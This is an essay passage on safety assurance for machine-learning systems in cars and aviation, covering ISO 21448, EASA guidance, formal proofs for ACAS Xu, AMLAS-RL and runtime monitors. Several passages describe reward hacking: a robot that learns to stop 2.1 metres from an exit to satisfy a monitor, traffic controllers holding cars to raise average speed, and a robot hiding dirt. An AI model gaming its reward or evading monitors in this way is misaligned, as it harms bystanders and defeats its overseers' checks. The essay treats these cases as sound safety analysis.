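That remark concerned an early version of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a car works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. ISO published the full version in 2022. Developers who follow it sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They address known hazards by redesigning the car or restricting where it drives, and look for unknown ones with simulations and test drives. They continue until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

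Under ISO 21448, an incomplete specification counts as a possible cause of harm, as does a weak sensor. The standard therefore tests the objective more directly than most rules do. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over would be a clear case of harm from an incomplete specification.

A search can still miss a rare scenario. If a car meets a scenario once every 100,000 kilometres on average, a test drive of that length has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Testers also have to recognise harms when they occur, such as a stalled taxi delaying a fire engine.

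Tambon and colleagues criticized the early version for having no strict criteria for problems particular to machine learning, such as unfamiliar inputs. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, gives more specific guidance on AI in road vehicles. Developers derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, work out what data it needs, and build an argument that the component is safe enough. This process could reveal that a dataset contains too few pedestrians at night. But if the vehicle's safety requirements don't cover fire engines, the requirements for the AI component probably won't either.

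### Rules for aviation

European aviation has more detailed guidance, though much of it is still in draft. EASA has issued a Concept Paper describing what it expects from applicants and has proposed formal rules in NPA 2025-07. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing a technical standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

| Document | Latest known status | Reinforcement learning |
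|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Excluded |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft from June 2026, comments closed in August | Included |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Builds on Issue 02 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in October 2026, due on 31 December | Separate report due in June 2027 |

Systems that learn from a reward are therefore the last to get guidance. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) describes as the final Concept Paper planned under its current programme, also extends the guidance to systems that operate with a remote human user or none. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the separate report as a "gap analysis", which suggests that ED-324 will not fully cover reinforcement learning when it is first published.

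Issue 02, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is the most complete published account of how an applicant would deal with the intended function:

1. The applicant identifies the users and their tasks, and describes how and where the system will operate. Representatives of the users take part in planning, design and validation.
2. The applicant turns this description into requirements and validates each one. Experts review the list of operating conditions.
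3. The applicant chooses a loss function and describes how it relates to the measures of performance.
4. Engineers train the model, freeze it and test it against the requirements.

Either of the first two steps could reveal an omission. Yet most of the new guidance concerns data, training and testing, because EASA considers that existing methods for conventional systems already cover the validation of requirements. Those methods have worked well in aviation, but mostly for functions that engineers could describe in full. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully through requirements.

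The choice of participants matters too. EASA defines end users as people who interact with the system, which includes pilots and air traffic controllers but not people who live under a flight path. In the hospital, the pharmacist would take part, but a patient who needs the emergency exit might not.

The third step checks that the loss agrees with the performance measures, but not that either is complete. If the hospital measures its robot by deliveries and journey times, a reward based on those two measures passes the check.

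### What a generalisation bound covers

EASA also wants applicants to show how much worse a model might perform in use than in training. One tool is a generalisation bound. Let *n* be the number of training examples, and let *d* measure how complicated a pattern the family of models can fit. Except with probability δ, the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate in use is less than

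√( [*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)] / *n* ).

With a million examples, a *d* of 10,000 and a δ of 0.05, the bound is about 0.23. A model that made mistakes on 1 per cent of its training data could therefore make mistakes up to 24 per cent of the time in use. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests using a large, separate test set to get a tighter bound.

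Even a very tight bound would cover only errors measured against the labels. The health algorithm that ranked patients by predicted spending could have had almost the same error in use as in training and still underestimated the needs of the same groups.

### Unintended behaviour

EASA's argument that a model has no unintended behaviour depends largely on showing that testing was complete. Applicants confirm that their tests cover every requirement and every pair of operating conditions, and that the data represent the conditions in which the system will work. Methods for explaining the model's behaviour add support.

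Testing conditions in pairs saves a great deal of work, because ten conditions divided into four ranges each give 720 pairs of ranges but more than a million full combinations. These tests could miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. Even a test that made the robot stop at the exit would record a pass if it measured only whether the medicine arrived.

EASA partly anticipates this problem. It asks for some test cases that engineers have not derived from the requirements, and it has a separate assessment of ethical and social effects. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists loss of skill and environmental impact among the subjects of that assessment, so an applicant would have to consider whether a system was eroding air traffic controllers' skills. These subjects help because they cover harms outside the system's main function, but an applicant could complete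 the assessment without thinking of a harm that none of them covers.

The formal rules are likely to follow the same approach, because EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, uses Issue 02 as the basis for the rules. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that NPA 2025-07 addresses unintended behaviour and inputs from outside the intended operating conditions. The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system's function can be and forbids learning during operation. Companies would have to define measurable performance indicators and monitor them in service. Monitoring could reveal an unexpected harm if it affected one of the indicators, but companies cannot choose an indicator for a harm they have not considered.

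Under Issue 02, EASA will not at first accept machine learning components at the two most demanding assurance levels. This limit on criticality may protect people better than any of the testing rules, because a system with an incomplete objective should have less power to cause harm. But it also keeps machine learning out of functions where it might prevent accidents.

NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the European Union's AI Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires an analysis of "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

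That wording covers more than the hazards a company has already listed. For instance, Uber trained its test drivers to expect jaywalkers, so it could hardly have claimed that a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk was unforeseeable. It is harder to say whether a company should foresee that its training process will discover a particular harmful shortcut. But several published examples describe traffic controllers that stop cars to raise the average speed, so a regulator could reasonably decide that a company should foresee that shortcut.

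*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) objects that neither NPA 2025-07 nor ED-324 contains a criterion for whether the document that governs an AI system is structurally complete. Such a criterion would help find missing parts, such as limits on where the system may operate. It could not establish that the list of hazards was complete, because a document can have a section on hazards that omits some of them.

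The same work attributes part of the difficulty to AI systems that give different outputs for the same input. This matters less for the frozen models EASA would accept, since engineers can normally make a frozen network's output repeatable. The greater difficulty is that engineers usually have to infer a network's behavior from samples.

### Proofs about a collision avoidance network

A formal proof can cover every input in a range, which testing samples cannot do. The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), its table of instructions for turns is more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180. The latest flight management computers from one large supplier have 512 megabytes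 of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space, and used the program Reluplex to prove ten properties of early versions of these networks.

One property concerns another aircraft that is straight ahead, a short distance away and flying towards the drone. For every such situation within a stated range of distances, angles and speeds, the network must not choose "clear of conflict", which means giving no instruction. Reluplex checks a property like this by searching for a counterexample:

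1. Engineers write down the range of inputs and the output that the network must not give.
2. The program looks for an input within the range that leads to the forbidden output.
3. Each artificial neuron in the network either passes a positive number on unchanged or replaces a negative one with zero. If the program knows which of the two every neuron is doing, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method can determine whether they allow a counterexample.
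4. The number of combinations doubles with every neuron, so the program considers the two cases for a neuron separately only when it has to.
5. If no case allows a counterexample, the property is true for every input in the range.

Suppose a tiny network has one input *x*, the speed at which two aircraft are approaching each other. It gives a warning if

3 × max(0, *x* − 2) − 4

is above zero. Engineers want to prove that it warns whenever *x* is between 4 and 6. If the neuron's output is zero, *x* must be 2 or less, which is outside the range. If the neuron passes its input on, the formula becomes 3*x* − 10, which is at least 2 throughout the range. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the property holds.

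At a speed of 3, however, the result is −1 and the network gives no warning. The proof is still correct, because it covers only speeds from 4 to 6. If people also need a warning at 3, somebody has to notice that and write another property.

The head-on property for ACAS Xu has similar limits. It only requires the network to advise some turn, so a network could satisfy it and still advise a turn towards a third aircraft. Christensen and colleagues add that the computation needed for this kind of proof grows exponentially with the size of the network. In practice, Reluplex can prove selected properties or check small input regions, but it cannot check whether a network agrees with the whole lookup table it approximates.

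### Perfect agreement with the table

Christensen and colleagues use a different method, called a Safety Net, to obtain that agreement for two simplified collision avoidance systems:

1. They train a network to reproduce the original table.
2. They compare the network with the table at every point in the table's grid of situations.
3. They store the correct instruction for every point where the network is wrong.
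4. In flight, the system checks this store of corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97 per cent of the data, which would leave at most 30,000 corrections to store for every million grid points. A worse network would need more corrections, but the network and corrections together would be just as accurate. The method made the system that advises turns almost a thousand times smaller and the one that advises climbs and descents more than ten times smaller. Christensen and colleagues checked agreement point by point, whereas an earlier study had proved it over whole regions of continuous inputs.

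They describe the result as 100 per cent correct, meaning it matches the original table at every grid point. An earlier certification argument for this design treats the table as the formal specification, so matching it counts as meeting every requirement. This deals convincingly with errors from compressing the table, which are dangerous because a wrong instruction could turn one aircraft towards another.

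Engineers calculated the ACAS X tables from a model of traffic and a list of costs. The 2012 table gave unnecessary instructions near parallel runways because of a gap in the traffic model. A Safety Net built from that table would have reproduced all of these instructions and still passed its verification.

### A safety argument for a delivery vehicle

Engineers usually combine proofs and test results in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building such an argument for a machine learning component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to agents that learn from a reward and demonstrates the resulting method, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated vehicle that carries goods to a destination.

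The vehicle has two driven wheels and uses 48 range readings to sense the goal, an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. The zones could damage the goods, and hitting the obstacle ends the mission.

The method has six stages. In the first, the engineers work out what could go wrong and allocate safety requirements to the learned component. They used a technique called HAZOP, in which a team considers each part of a design and asks what would happen if it did too much, too little or something else. This produced three requirements:

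- The vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions.
- It must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It must hit the obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions.

AMLAS-RL assumes at this stage that the system's safety requirements are correct. Imrie and colleagues say that evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the whole system. This division of work is sensible because the people training a navigation policy may know little about the goods the system carries. But a successful AMLAS-RL argument can be no better than the evidence that the requirements are correct.

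In the second stage, the engineers translate the requirements into a form they can use for training and identify those that conflict with the main goal. Avoiding the zones and the obstacle can make a journey longer, so a policy may violate these requirements. The third stage produces plans for training and testing. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

The developers write the reward and train the policy in the fourth stage. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to its goal, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for a collision. This reward does not quite match the requirements, because the vehicle loses 20 points over ten missions whether it spends 20 steps in the zones on every mission or 200 steps on one and none on the other nine. Only the first case meets the requirement.

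The fifth stage is independent verification. The team ran 500 missions from random positions and 250 from positions close to the obstacle. It also used 5,000 missions to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, then used a program to calculate the probability of each outcome from that model.

| | Reached the goal in time | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
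| **Requirement** | **At least 60%** | **At most 20** | **At most 10%** |
| Developers' own test | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.6% |
| Random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed when it started from random positions but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. The developers' own test had not detected these failures. This is a good reason to use independent testers who look for difficult situations instead of relying on average results.

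The passes do not firmly establish that the vehicle meets the requirements. The second requirement sets a limit for the vehicle, but the tests report only an average over missions. If the vehicle spent no steps in the zones in half the missions and 31 steps there in the other half, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would break the limit. The success rates are also very close to 60 per cent. With 500 missions, a result of 60.8 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 65 per cent.

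A formal check can easily miss its purpose, because a program could verify a mistaken formula as rigorously as the intended one. The published formulas define outcome 2 as a collision and outcome 3 as reaching the goal, but then require outcome 2 in at least 60 per cent of missions. As written, the vehicle passes only if it collides in at least that share of missions. The reward formula also subtracts −10 for a collision, which would add 10 points. The explanation in the text and the results suggest that both are printing errors.

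AMLAS-RL tests the reward, because the verification team judges the vehicle by the safety requirements rather than the reward it earns. It also gives engineers some chances to discover that the requirements are incomplete. In the last stage, they watch the trained policy as part of the complete system and record sequences of behaviour. Imrie and colleagues suggest that the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. None of the three requirements forbids this, so a person would have to see it happen and realise that it matters. The engineers could then add a requirement.

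The hospital robot could pass the same process. If its requirements covered only deliveries, collisions and battery life, it would meet all of them and still stop in front of the exit on one trip in ten. It would be most likely to fail in the last stage, where an observer who happened to know the fire regulations might notice the blocked exit.

### Runtime monitors

If engineers cannot prove that a policy is safe, they can add a runtime monitor, which checks the system while it operates and takes over when something goes wrong. Imrie and colleagues mention a version called shielding, in which a predefined safe action replaces a dangerous one chosen by the policy. For the hospital robot, the monitor could make the robot drive on whenever the policy tries to stop within two metres of an emergency exit. This would work regardless of the reward and require no retraining.

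Designers would have to anticipate that a robot might block an exit before they could build a monitor for it, because a monitor needs a quantity to measure, a limit and an action to take when the system crosses the limit. Monitors for speed, battery charge and distance from people would all show normal readings while the robot blocked the exit.

EASA also expects monitors that detect inputs outside the conditions the system was designed for. These seem more general, because nobody has to predict the particular harm that might follow. They are fairly simple when the inputs are a few numbers, such as altitude and speed, but much harder for camera images. They could help when a policy fails in unfamiliar conditions. But an incomplete objective causes harm just as readily in familiar ones, so monitors would not help with the robot that blocks the exit in a corridor it has visited hundreds of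 times.

A monitor can detect, by luck, a hazard that nobody listed in advance. The Cruise car stopped dragging the pedestrian only because it responded to a slipping wheel. Engineers can make such detections more likely by monitoring broad signs of trouble, such as unexpected resistance or long unexplained stops. But each added monitor also raises false alarms, which led Uber to delay its car's emergency braking.

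A policy can also learn to work around a monitor. If the engineers train the robot with the two-metre rule in place and the shorter route is still faster, the robot may learn to stop 2.1 metres from the exit. This satisfies the monitor but could leave too little room for a hospital bed. Adding the monitor only after training would avoid this, but the robot might then face interruptions it had never learned to handle.

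Finally, a monitor needs a safe action to fall back on. For a car or an aircraft, finding one is as hard as finding the harmless default that an impact penalty needs. A person has to judge whether the fallback is safe, and that judgment can leave something out, just as the original objective did.

### Hazard analysis or alignment

Safety engineers and alignment researchers disagree about what to conclude from these gaps. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that most serious accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. A component can meet its specification every time and still contribute to an accident. On this view, an incomplete reward is a new kind of flawed requirement, and engineers should address it by analysing the hazards of the whole system, including its operators and managers.

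Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who works on AI, argues that alignment with developers' intentions is not the same as safety. Safety engineering starts from the harm a system could cause, and a system that does what its developers intended can still hurt people if the developers were careless. The disagreement is partly about what "alignment" means. If the intended objective includes the wishes of everyone the system affects, a system that needlessly injures a bystander is misaligned even when its developers are satisfied.

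Leveson's method, called STPA, shows how much an analysis can find before anyone trains a model. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then take each command that a controller can give and ask how it could contribute to one of those losses. For the hospital robot's command to stop, the result might look like this:

| What goes wrong | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| The robot does not stop when it should | It hits a patient |
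| It stops where it should not | It blocks the emergency exit |
| It stops too late | It rolls into a doorway as a bed comes through |
| It stays stopped for too long | It delays a patient on the way to surgery |

The second row contains the requirement that the hospital's engineers forgot. The analysts found it without knowing anything about the reward or the training algorithm. This strongly supports the safety engineers, because a careful analysis can easily find the most famous side effects, such as broken vases and blocked exits.

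Alignment researchers reply that optimisation finds failures that no analyst has listed. Suppose a machine could misbehave in 100 ways, and engineers identify and prevent 95 of them. If a fault in conventional software were equally likely to cause any of the 100, only 5 per cent of faults would still lead to harm. But training favours behaviours that earn more reward, so if one of the remaining five does, a capable agent may learn to do it on every trip. The engineers would then have prevented much less than 95 per cent of the harm.

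The traffic controllers that held cars on a slip road to raise the average speed support this reply, since people who read the reward might easily have missed that strategy. But an analyst would only have needed to list "a car waits on the slip road for several minutes" as a hazard and test for it, whatever caused it. Analysts who describe hazards as outcomes can cover many routes to the same harm, including those that only an optimiser would find.

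This defence fails if nobody thinks of the outcome, or if the system can interfere with how people measure it, as the cleaning robot did by hiding dirt under a rug. A narrow controller with fixed sensors and a few possible actions has far fewer ways to interfere. The safety engineers' case is therefore strongest for the machines that regulators are likely to certify soon, and weaker for systems that can write software or plan over long periods.

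People who train a model can use hazard analysis to decide which outcomes to penalise and test. If the policy then finds a harmful shortcut in a simulator, analysts can add that hazard to their list. The ACAS X team worked in roughly this way when it tuned its penalties.

Researchers could measure how far hazard analysis solves the problem. One team would use it to list the hazards in a simulated task. Another would train agents of increasing ability on an incomplete reward for the same task and record the harm they did. If the list covered almost all of that harm, even for the most capable agents, Leveson's position would look much stronger. If the list covered a smaller share of the harm as the agents improved, the alignment researchers would have evidence that improving the list is not enough for more capable agents.
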